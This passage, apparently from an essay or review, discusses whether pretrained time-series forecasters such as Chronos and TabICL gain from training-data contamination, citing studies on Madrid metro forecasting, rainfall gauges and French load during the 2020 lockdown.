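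In an experiment they cite, Rodrigo and Ortiz found a larger effect for travel. They forecast metro ridership in Madrid in 2024 with a model trained on bus, train and road traffic. Extending those training series through the test period lowered the error from 439 to 248, or by 43%. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro, so this is probably close to the worst case.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found much less direct leakage in Chronos, a released model. Chronos forecast 299 stretches of daily rainfall records from its training files no better than 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not in those files. After adjusting for how hard each stretch was to forecast, they put any advantage below 5.2% of the cross-entropy, or 5.7% if they allowed for storms that hit several gauges.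 Chronos was probably trained on each day of these records only about once. When the researchers planted exact copies of series in the training data of several models, most of the models needed between 8 and 80 repetitions before they forecast those copies measurably better.

This comparison is reassuring about direct leakage, but less so about tests on 2020 data. Both groups of gauges recorded the same weather, so it does not measure whatever Chronos gained from related series. Lockdowns also affected thousands of series at once in similar ways, which gives a model many more chances to learn their effects than a single gauge's record does.

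Nobody seems to have tested a pretrained forecaster such as Chronos or Moirai on demand in spring 2020 after confirming that its training data exclude that period. Simeone doesn't check the models' training data for load series from that spring, and tests on the 2022–23 energy crisis have the same problem for any model trained on later data. Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data recorded after the newest training data of any model in the comparison, which means waiting for the next shock. A developer could get an answer sooner by retraining one of these models on data that end in February 2020.

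A result from the French lockdown comes close to such a test. Wang and colleagues used TabICL, a pretrained network, to forecast French daily load. TabICL was pretrained on artificial tables, so its pretraining data can't have included the pandemic. Its error more than quadrupled during the lockdown. However, TabICL is a general model for tables, and a model pretrained on real series with many breaks might adapt faster.
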